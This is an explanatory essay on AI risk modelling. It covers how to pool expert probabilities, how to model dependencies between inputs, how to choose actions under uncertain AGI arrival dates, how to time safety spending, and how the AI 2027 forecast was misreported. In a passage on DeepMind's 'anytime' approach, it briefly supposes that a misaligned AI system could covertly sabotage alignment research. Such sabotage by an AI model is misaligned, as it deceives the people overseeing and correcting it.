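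The results are skewed because low answers affect a product more than high ones do, and a very low probability at any one stage is enough to make the whole product small. Six stages at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. If one stage drops to 10%, the risk falls to 0.8%, but if that stage rises to 100% instead, the risk only reaches 7.8%.

This skew doesn't lower the average, however. When the inputs are independent,

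E[X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ],

so the average of the products is simply the product of the averages. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. Multiplying the average answers to each question gives 9.74%, and the economist attributed the small difference to missing answers. The simulation is useful for showing the spread, but it was not needed to find the average.

The 1.6% is instead the geometric mean of the odds, which some statisticians recommend for pooling forecasts. Several readers of the essay objected that this method gives the wrong answer when the numbers describe different situations we might be in. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The chance of catastrophe is then 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 25%.

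The objection is correct for this purpose. About 5% of the economist's results were risks of 50% or more. If we treat the share of results at each risk level as the probability of facing that risk, those results alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, so it can't be 1.6%. He replied that there was a reasonable case for either average and that the whole distribution mattered more than any summary. That is a fair defence of showing the distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% a suitable probability for a risk model.

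Mixing answers from different people also creates a problem that no choice of average can fix. Suppose an optimist gives each of three stages a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance. Their own estimates of the total risk are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. If we mix their answers at random for each stage, the average chance at each stage is 50%, and the average total risk drops to 12.5%. Most of the mixed results combine optimism about some stages with pessimism about others, a view that neither person holds.

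The economist looked for this effect after a reader raised it. Keeping each respondent's answers together, instead of mixing them across respondents, raised the ordinary average from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He thought this difference was tolerable in a field where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. But an error that nearly halves the average could change many decisions, and a modeller can avoid it with no extra effort by multiplying each person's answers together before averaging, as in the earlier example of three panellists. This also fits what the answers mean, since each person's probability for a later stage assumes that the earlier stages happened in the way that person imagines.

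The headline estimate also depends heavily on a few respondents. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any stage a probability below 10%.

His conclusion that we probably live in a "low-risk world" assumes that the spread of answers reflects a spread of possible facts, but it may reflect only a difference of opinion. One person could say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and another because they think the outcome will depend on luck right up to the end. More research could greatly reduce the first person's uncertainty but not the second's. A survey that collects a single number from each person can't distinguish between them.

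### Long chains and the choice of structure

Critics of Carlsmith's model object more generally that any argument with many necessary steps tends to produce a low probability. People hesitate to give extreme answers when they are unsure. If someone says 60% at each of six steps, the risk of catastrophe comes to 4.7%. If the same person instead considers six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and again says 60% each time, the chance of survival is 4.7% and the risk is over 95%.

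Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that catastrophe could be the default and that survival requires many things to go well. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He warned that people may give low probabilities simply because a model has many premises, and that they find it hard to fully imagine the earlier premises being true. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For example, someone without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases.

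As a test, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated it as an argument about avoiding catastrophe and got a matching 95%. These checks show that he was consistent, but they are weak evidence against bias because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would be to give the different versions to people who had seen none of them.

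A short argument can hide several necessary steps inside one premise, so it isn't automatically better than a longer one. But a modeller can treat the structure as uncertain, as well as the inputs. Suppose one model gives a 5% risk and another, in which several separate routes lead to catastrophe, gives 30%. Weighting the first model at 70% and the second at 30% gives an overall risk of 12.5%. The weights are a matter of judgement. Reporting the separate results is also useful, because an action that makes sense under one structure may be pointless under the other.

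How much the arrival date matters also depends on the structure of the risk model. It may matter little in a chain of probabilities where alignment is either easy or hard from the start, but it matters a great deal in a model of a race against alignment research. Two modellers could agree on every probability in Carlsmith's argument and still disagree about how much the risk would change if the median date moved by ten years.

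### Ways to represent the links

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. It recommends setting out the causal steps from hazard to harm before estimating any numbers, so that the calculation can account for links between the steps. The techniques it reviews include Bayesian networks and copulas, which other fields already use.

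The simplest approach is to split the model into scenario branches. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems soon take over most AI research. In that case, a dangerous system has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise it has a 20% chance of arriving by then and would carry a 5% risk. The chance of a catastrophe from a system that arrives by 2035 is

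0.4 × 0.8 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.2 × 5% = 7.0%.

A modeller who ignored the link would average each input first. The average chance of arrival is 44% and the average risk is 11%, which multiply to only 4.8%. The missing 2.2 percentage points are the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Branches work well when one or two questions account for most of the links. They also make it easier to answer questions that otherwise combine very different situations. Participants in a workshop on Carlsmith's model found his fourth premise hard to assess because a single probability had to cover two such situations. Even if alignment is hard, some developers might have built safe systems that could help defend against dangerous ones. In other cases, the dangerous system might appear too suddenly for anyone to respond.

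With many linked inputs, the number of branches grows quickly, and a Bayesian network becomes more practical. This is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows connect it to the quantities that depend on it directly. For each node, the modeller gives probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it, which are called its parents. The probability of a complete outcome is then

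P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the example above, arrows would run from "AI takes over AI research" to both the arrival date and the conditional risk. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. If a dangerous system arrives by 2035, the chance that AI had taken over AI research rises from 40% to 73%, because that branch contributes 32 of the 44 percentage points in the chance of arrival. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 11% to 16% because the more dangerous branch has become more likely, even though the early arrival does not make any particular system more dangerous.

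A copula is useful when a modeller already has a curve for each date and wants to link the dates without changing the curves. In the most common version, the computer draws two random numbers from a bell curve, with a chosen correlation between them. It converts each number to a percentile and finds the date at that percentile on the corresponding cumulative curve. If the correlation is strongly positive, an early draw for dangerous AI will usually come with an early draw for alignment.

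The table shows how often alignment comes first in a hypothetical race. For simplicity, both dates follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 years, although real timeline distributions are skewed.

| Correlation between the dates | Alignment's median is 4 years later | Alignment's median is 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% |

A moderate correlation hardly matters when the median dates for AI and alignment are close together, as they were in the economist's survey. But when alignment is expected much later than AI, correlation can remove almost all the chance of alignment arriving in time. A modeller should therefore try several correlations before putting much effort into estimating one.

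A single correlation is also a crude description of a link, because the two dates might be closely connected if progress is fast but almost unrelated if it is slow. The commonly used Gaussian (bell-curve) copula can't represent this pattern well. Scenario branches are usually clearer when the modeller knows what causes the link, while a copula makes sense when the link seems real but its cause is unknown.

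Nobody has observed repeated arrivals of dangerous AI, so the strength of each link between the arrival date and another input has to be estimated by judgement. It helps to ask experts conditional questions, such as "If this system arrived in 2030, when would you expect a solution to alignment?", because most people find these easier than choosing a correlation. When combining answers from several experts, the modeller should keep each expert's answers together.

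An interactive version of Carlsmith's argument shows why this last step matters. Users can enter their own six probabilities or select those of the experts who reviewed his report, and compare the total risk that each person's answers imply. This comparison preserves any tendency of the same reviewer to be pessimistic throughout. The program can also fit a separate distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question, which loses that tendency. It has no explicit arrival date, so a user who wants to compare arrival in 2030 with arrival in 2050 has to run it twice and reconsider all the later probabilities each time.

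### Dates that respond to forecasts and policies

The arrival date affects other inputs, but they can also affect it. People can change the date, and a published forecast may be one of their reasons for trying. A forecast of early AI could persuade investors to pay for more data centres, which would bring the date forward, or persuade a government to regulate, which would push it back.

Suppose that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast. Investors react to a published probability p by raising the true chance to 30% + 0.2p. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the true chance becomes 36%. Publishing 36% raises it to 37.2%, and so on. The only forecast that correctly allows for its own effect is the one that satisfies

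p = 0.30 + 0.2p,

which gives 37.5%. If the main reaction is regulation instead, and the true chance is 30% − 0.2p, the consistent forecast is 25%. In practice nobody knows the size of these reactions, and one more forecast among many may have hardly any effect. The problem is more serious for an official estimate that automatically triggers spending or restrictions.

Events in the risk model can also change the arrival date. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power use in some countries, and suggests that frightening AI failures could lead to restrictions that now seem out of the question. A modeller who simulates a major AI accident in 2029 but leaves all later arrival dates unchanged is assuming that nobody would react to the accident.

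A model of a policy needs the arrival dates that would result if a government adopted it. These can differ a lot from the dates one would expect after hearing that the policy had passed. Suppose fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely, and governments are more likely to pass a restrictive law when progress is fast.

| Progress in AI | Chance that the law passes | AI by 2030 without the law | AI by 2030 with the law |
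|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 5% |

If we hear that the law has passed, progress is probably fast, and the chance of AI by 2030 is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. If we hear that it has failed, the chance is 20%. The law delays AI whether progress is fast or slow, but comparing these two figures could suggest that it brings AI forward. Passing the law regardless of progress would lower the overall chance of AI by 2030 from 35% to 22.5%, and these are the figures to use in a model of the law's effect.

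The policy may also change the conditional risk, so the modeller needs a second set of those figures too:

expected risk under a policy = Σ P(period | policy) × r(period | policy),

where "policy" means that someone puts the policy into effect, not merely that we learn it has passed. The economist's comparison of 2024 with 2070 changed only the date of invention and left the time needed to solve alignment as it was. A real law might pay for more safety researchers, which would make the delay more valuable, or deny them access to the most advanced systems, which would make it less valuable.

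Published timelines rarely include both of the curves this calculation requires. For example, the AI Futures Project's full-speed dates could serve as the curve for a world without restrictions, but they don't show what would happen under a particular law.

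## Choosing actions when the arrival date is uncertain

Estimating separate dates and risks for every policy is difficult when forecasters disagree about even one timeline curve. Many decisions depend on only a small part of the timeline distribution. Often this is a single probability, and the estimate just has to be on the correct side of a threshold.

### The probability at which the choice changes

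Imagine a research group that can afford one of two projects. The fast project is worth 1 unit whenever AI arrives. The slow project takes five years and is worth 3 units, but only if AI arrives after that. If p is the chance that arrival is more than five years away, the slow project has an expected value of 3p, so it is the better choice when

3p > 1, or p > 1/3.

The group doesn't have to agree on a date to use this rule. Anyone whose median date is more than five years away puts p at 50% or more and should choose the slow project, whether that median is 2035 or 2095. The slow project is the better choice even under Kokotajlo's distribution. His figures from March 2026 imply a 37% to 50% chance that arrival was more than five years away, which makes the slow project worth 1.1 to 1.5 units. Ord puts the chance at about 80%, which makes it worth 2.4. The two men define the milestone slightly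 differently, but neither estimate is close enough to the threshold for this to matter much.

Some people's timelines do favor the fast project. Ord quotes Amodei's February 2025 statement that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come no later than 2030. If "almost certainly" means 90%, someone who held this view in March 2026 would value the slow project at no more than 0.3 units and should choose the fast one.

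Changing the slow project can also turn a harmless disagreement into one that matters:

| Slow project | Chance needed that AI arrives later | Kokotajlo's distribution | Ord's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 3, takes five years | 33% | 37–50%, choose slow | 80%, choose slow |
| Worth 1.5, takes five years | 67% | 37–50%, choose fast | 80%, choose slow |
| Worth 3, ready in January 2037 | 33% | 24%, choose fast | Over 50%, choose slow |
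| Worth 10, ready in January 2037 | 10% | 24%, choose slow | Over 50%, choose slow |

It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before debating timelines. If everyone's estimates fall on the same side of it, the group can start work without settling the disagreement.

The values of the projects are guesses too, and they may depend on the arrival date. Let G be the advantage of the fast project if AI arrives early, and H the advantage of the slow project if it arrives late. The slow project is better when

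p > G / (G + H).

In the original example, G is 1 and H is 2, so the threshold is again one third. But the fast project's results might go out of date. McAleese notes that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short. If the fast project is worth only half a unit after a late arrival, H rises to 2.5 and the threshold falls to 29%. People may also be so unprepared for an early arrival that the same work does twice as much good then. That would make G 2 and raise the threshold to 50%, and the fast project would be the better choice under Kokotajlo's distribution.

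*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy given a particular timeline. It treats leverage and the timeline's probability as separate inputs, which avoids counting the importance of early arrival twice.

### Planning for both early and late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts continue to disagree, and someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that hardly any of those experts see things more clearly than they do. Many of these experts have broad distributions themselves, so the supposed short-timeline and long-timeline camps overlap considerably.

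He warns policymakers not to pick a convenient date or wait until the experts agree. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away before the events happen, when only the bluntest responses will be left. In the two-project example, a group that delays its decision by two years won't have the results of the slow project for seven.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because we would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little of this hedging. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival.

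Ord argues for also preparing for late arrival because some slow projects can achieve a great deal. Founding a research field, building an organisation or training students will rarely beat quicker options over three years, but the benefits can compound over ten or twenty. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Most new organisations don't grow like that, but a project with a small chance of such growth can still have a high expected value.

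Ord also uses the example of writing a book. He allows about five years for planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and readers' responses. He used to think this was too long. But he gives only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book still has 80% of the expected value it would have without a deadline.

This calculation assumes the whole benefit arrives in year five. A book that keeps influencing people for decades would lose more. If half of its value came after twelve years, which is roughly Ord's median, that half would have only a 50% chance of arriving in time, and the book would keep 65% of its value instead of 80%. That reduction is still modest compared with the difference between a person's best and second-best options, which Ord says is often several-fold.

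Ord cautions that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work done today gets an extra multiplier, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. In the two-project example, someone who accepts Ord's 80% should switch to the fast project if this multiplier is greater than 2.4. He guesses that when a person's best option before allowing for timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

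One reader replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He thought that early-arrival worlds were riskier, that they were easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that work aimed at them would usually be useful later too. He also gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. At that probability, the original slow project would still be worth more than the fast one (1.5 units), so his conclusion depends mainly on leverage. Better timeline estimates would do little to settle this disagreement, which is about which kinds of work are useful.

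How easily work transfers also depends on how much the world changes. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord expects different leaders, new technical methods, perhaps different leading companies, and a public that may have strong opinions about AI. He therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on approaches that suit only today's circumstances, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected.

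Some work is also best done in a particular order. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identified considerations that favour early work, such as setting a field's direction and starting research whose steps must be done in sequence. But people see distant problems less clearly, so work that depends on the details of the final system may be better done late. Someone might therefore train researchers now and leave much of the detailed engineering until later, even if their timeline distribution doesn't change.

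A large community doesn't have to choose one project. As it puts more people on a project, each extra person usually adds less. If the value of each project grows with the square root of the share of resources it receives, and x is the share given to the fast project, the total value is

√x + 3p√(1 − x),

and the best share for the fast project is 1 / (1 + 9p²). Someone who gives late arrival an 80% chance should put 15% of the resources into the fast project. At 50% the share rises to 31%, at one third it is half, and at 10% it is 92%. Here the best plan includes some of each project at every probability between these values, without any special aversion to risk.

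### What governments and developers can prepare now

Governments face a similar choice, but acting too early and acting too late both have serious drawbacks. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments might regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, evaluation tools and monitoring that would have been useful anyway.

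The opposing argument is that early preparation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, a loss that goes unnoticed because the work was never done. Sarma and colleagues add that the appeal to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending.

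Suppose, to illustrate the disagreement between the two sides, that a preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI arrives early. It is worth buying if the chance of early arrival is above 5%. If hidden costs bring the true price to $5 billion, the threshold rises to 25%. Kokotajlo's 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term would justify the preparation at either price, while a 10% chance would justify it only at $1 billion. The argument for early preparation is therefore strong for cheap measures with lasting uses, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. It is much weaker for broad restrictions, whose costs are larger and harder to estimate.

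Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position by sorting policies according to how much they depend on the timeline. They would first fund work that is useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and by whatever method: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. By contrast, strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AI will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't. Officials who adopt a policy like these should state the assumption behind it and decide in advance when to reconsider that assumption.

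Calling the favoured investments "useful under any timeline" slightly overstates their value. A new testing institute that takes four years to become competent won't help much if the dangerous system arrives in two. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposals might not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines, and recommend starting immediately with those that officials can carry out quickly.

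They also want government support for AI research and computing infrastructure to continue regardless of timelines, because stopping and starting is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. This is reasonable as a way to pursue American leadership in AI, which is one of their aims. But the same support could bring the arrival date forward, so a risk modeller shouldn't treat it as neutral.

The report's advice on reassessment is not fully settled. Its summary calls for the explicit, observable triggers described earlier, but a later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that would automatically lead to a policy response. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people disagree about what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, without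 any single event causing a dramatic change in policy.

The two passages are compatible if the trigger starts a review instead of a particular policy. The review needs a date and someone responsible for it, or officials could let repeated milestones pass without acting. They would also have to move fast. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but by September Epoch AI had declared the collection's hardest tier saturated.

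Governments can wait for measurable economic effects before changing labour policy only if they already have the means to respond. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administrative work. If AI replaced a wide range of office workers within months, a government that had waited for those effects before building these programmes would be far too late.

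AI companies can rely less on timeline estimates by using Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach, which keeps safeguards ready for use at any point. Shah and colleagues justify this approach because the arrival date is uncertain and because they assume developers will keep using today's methods, which combine large amounts of computing power and data with learning, search and better algorithms. If these methods could produce a dangerous system at short notice, a company needs safeguards that work with them.

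Shah and colleagues consider what would happen if this assumption failed. If today's methods stalled before they produced dangerous systems, much of the safety work would become irrelevant, but there would also be much less danger. If a different method replaced them, the danger would remain and many of the plans would no longer be appropriate. The anytime approach therefore hedges against uncertainty about the date but not about the method. This limitation matters more if arrival is late, because researchers would have had longer to find a new method.

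The approach could also have lasting benefits that the two-project example leaves out. Shah and colleagues expect aligned AI systems to help align their successors, and eventually to do this better than people could, so an early success could make later work much easier. They don't expect the same benefit from safeguards that only restrain a misaligned system, because such a system might sabotage the research in ways that people would find hard to detect.

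### From a timeline distribution to a spending plan

A funder has to decide how much to spend each year as well as which projects to support. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that turns a timeline distribution into a yearly spending plan. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

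In its simplest form, the model has two quantities that change over time, money M and safety research R:

M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

Here x is the amount spent each year, r is the rate at which unspent money grows, and η sets how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Cook took η to be 0.3, which means that doubling the budget produces only 23% more research. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of the research done by then,

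Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))),

where R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l makes the curve steeper or shallower. A computer then searches for the spending plan that maximises

∫ f(t) Q(t) dt,

where f(t) is the height of the timeline distribution, as before. Money spent now produces research in time for early arrival, while money saved grows and can pay for more research if arrival is late. The full model includes influence over AI developers, which fades faster than research does. It also gives less weight to success in later years, by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes and for events that would make the work useless.

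Cook and Corlouer ran the model with three median dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, it would have a 25% chance of going well on the easy setting, 10% on the medium and 4% on the hard. The table gives the average share of the money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Their write-up contains slightly different figures for the later dates on the hard setting, so the table shows ranges there.

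| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that real funders in this area were spending at most 3% a year. Every rate in the table is higher, so people with medians twenty years apart could agree that funders should spend more. They would still disagree about how much more, especially if they thought the problem was hard, because the best rate for a 2030 median is then several times the best rate for a 2050 median.

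A harder problem also calls for faster spending if the median arrival date is 2030, but for slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve is probably the reason. Extra research makes little difference while the chance of success is very low, and much more once the chance reaches the steep middle part. A funder who expects to have decades can save until there is enough money to reach that part.

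These percentages are too uncertain to adopt directly. The model has around 40 inputs that users can set, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, and sometimes no more than that. The model doesn't properly represent research that other people pay for, which would matter most if AGI arrives late. It also assumes that spending can't change the arrival date. More than half of the wealth behind the estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published. A median of 2030 was eight years away then and is four years away now, so a funder with that median today would have to run the model again.

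The model also assumes there is only one funder. A real funder controls part of the money and has to consider whether others will spend less in response. One commenter thought the model's approach was broadly right for somebody who could allocate the whole budget, but that it contained mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. AI developers also pay for safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) represents safety knowledge as a stock that reduces danger, and examines who should pay for the computing power to build it, and when.

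Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges to find plans that do well across many situations. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these figures are preliminary, but they again exceed the 3% funders were spending.

### When a better forecast is worth paying for

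Information about the arrival date has value for a decision only if it could change what someone does. In the two-project example, a perfect forecast would let the group choose the slow project if AI will arrive late and the fast one if it will arrive early. The expected value would then be 1 + 2p. Without the forecast, the group gets either 1 or 3p, whichever is larger. The difference is the most that it should pay for any forecast:

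| Chance that arrival is over five years away | Best value without a forecast | Value with a perfect forecast | Most the forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 33% | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

A perfect forecast is worth most at the threshold, where the group is least sure which project to choose. Real forecasting research only shifts the group's probability. If the group starts at 80% and a study would move it to either 70% or 90%, the study is worth nothing, because the slow project is better in both cases. If the group starts at 40% and the study is equally likely to move it to 20% or 60%, the group would choose the fast project at 20% and the slow project at 60%. The average value would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 units, so the study is worth 0.2 units.

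Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, applied the same idea to the spending model, comparing a "short" timeline distribution (median 2027) with a "medium" one (median 2039). According to his summary, a funder who moved from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changed the spending plan to match, would raise the discounted chance of success by about 40%. Moving the other way would raise it by about 20%. These increases are relative, so a 40% gain would turn a 10% chance into 14%.

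In his list of results, he states the opposite, that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines benefit most. It isn't clear which statement is right. The more useful finding is that changing one's confidence in either timeline by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference. Even moving from 40% to 60% had very little effect on the best spending plan.

In the example with diminishing returns, a community that gives late arrival a 50% chance, when it should give it 80%, would put 31% of its resources into the fast project instead of the ideal 15%. It would lose only about 2% of the achievable value. When people can divide their resources, moderate errors in the probability lead to moderate errors in the division, and divisions near the best one achieve almost as much value. Better forecasts are worth much more when the choice is all or nothing, or when someone is very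 confident and wrong.

Sarma and colleagues think better forecasting would help governments mainly in deciding what to watch and when to reconsider a policy. They care more about reducing the risk of surprise than about predicting an exact date. In the two-project example, a warning one year before AI arrives could be more useful than a better estimate of the median arrival date, provided the group can finish the fast project in that year.

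### When no single distribution seems justified

So far, every calculation has used one probability for each person. Some critics object that the evidence doesn't justify such precise numbers. One describes a modeller who must choose between 2040 and 2050 as the median arrival date for AGI and has no good reason to prefer either. Picking 2045 would not reflect the evidence any better. The critic would use every median from 2040 to 2050 and report the range of results. He still claims some knowledge, because he thinks the pace of progress justifies rejecting a median of 2060.

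The group can choose a project without settling on an exact value of p if its whole probability range lies on one side of the threshold. If the group thinks p is between 50% and 80%, the slow project is worth between 1.5 and 2.4 units and is better throughout the range. If the range is 10–25%, the fast project is better throughout.

A range of 20–60% includes the threshold. The slow project is worth between 0.6 and 1.8 units, and the fast project is worth 1. The group can't rank the projects if it requires one to be better at every probability in the range. The lack of a ranking may accurately reflect what the group knows, though some people would see it as a failure of the method. The group still needs another rule for deciding what to do, because doing nothing is also a choice.

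One rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Another is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a plan's value falls below that of the best available plan at the same probability.

| Plan | Value if p = 20% | Value if p = 60% | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Slow project | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One third fast, two thirds slow | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

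The worst-case rule selects the fast project. The regret rule selects the slow one if the group must choose a single project, and puts two thirds of the resources into the slow project if the group can divide them. So the choice of rule matters as much here as the disagreement about timelines did. The worst-case rule can also be extremely cautious. If the range were 30–95%, it would still select the fast project, giving up a possible 2.85 units to avoid a loss of 0.1.

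Another weakness of ranges is that somebody has to choose their ends. If the range were 35–60% instead of 20–60%, the slow project would be better across the whole range. People who can't justify a median of 45 may find it just as hard to justify a lower limit of 20% instead of 35%. A range is easier to defend when its ends come from something definite, such as the curves from two wordings of a survey question.

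Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making for problems such as long-term water planning. In this method, analysts use computers to test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, rather than to calculate the best plan for one distribution. They look for the conditions in which a plan performs badly, then try to improve it. Cook's random draws are related but differ because averaging the results requires a probability distribution over all the inputs.

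In the two-project example, the analysts would find that the slow project does badly when AI arrives within five years, and might add a way out. The group could start the slow project and switch to the fast one if there is a clear warning of early arrival. If w is the chance that a warning comes in time, given early arrival, this plan is worth

3p + (1 − p)w,

assuming that there are no false alarms and switching costs nothing. With w at 60%, the plan is worth 1.08 units when p is 20% and 2.04 units when p is 60%. It is better than both original projects across the whole range, although the group still can't say how likely late arrival is. The new plan needs a warning that works more than half the time, and nobody has tested one. With w at 30%, it is worth 0.84 units at the low end of the range and 1.92 at the high end, so the group again can't rank it against the fast project.

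## Reporting, checking and revising the estimate

If a safeguard takes three years to build, the timeline estimate that justified it will be revised several times along the way. The people paying for the safeguard need to know exactly what the original estimate meant, or they can't tell whether a later one is a reason to change their plans. The reception of *AI 2027* shows how easily this information gets lost.

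### How a scenario became a prediction

By its authors' count, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks of its publication in April 2025. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode for AGI at the time, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team was open about this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author asked whether they really expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no". The website also gave the later median in a footnote, but far more people will have seen the title.

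Lifland and Kokotajlo later published a dated record of their medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They use "AGI" to mean the same expert-level system as in the distribution Ord described. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
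|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 |

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

The newspaper stories about a delay appeared around the beginning of 2026, when the medians were at their latest. According to the two forecasters, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several outlets also took the date on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but comparing his old mode with his new median makes the delay look like three and a half. Lifland explained in the comments on *Clarifying how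 our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the team wrote to every outlet. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong. The forecasters accept some of the blame for not displaying their old medians or their new mode prominently.

Ord warned in his essay for Forethought that a named year may pass without incident, and that people may then dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this to happen in 2027. Academics may intend a named year as a median, but he thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. This misreading could lead to bad decisions as well as damaged reputations. A government that cancelled its preparations in January 2028 because "the 2027 prediction failed" would be reacting to a claim Kokotajlo never made, since at publication he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by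 then.

### What to state along with the date

Most of these misunderstandings would be harder to make if the date always came with a few other facts. The table lists those facts for the estimate Ord described in March 2026, using the example of a safeguard that will be ready in January 2029.

| What to state | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
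| Conditions | Unclear whether it allows for governments slowing AI down |
| Percentiles | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
| Source and date | Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 |
| Pooling method | None, because this is one person's judgement, informed by a computer model |
| Result | 28% chance that the safeguard comes too late |
| Result with a rival distribution | About 10% with Ord's, which concerns a slightly different event |

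A newspaper could write, "In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030, and at least a 10% chance that it still wouldn't have done so by 2050." This is better than "A leading expert predicts that human-level AI will arrive in 2030," and almost as easy to read. A risk report should also give the chance, under both distributions, that the safeguard comes too late.

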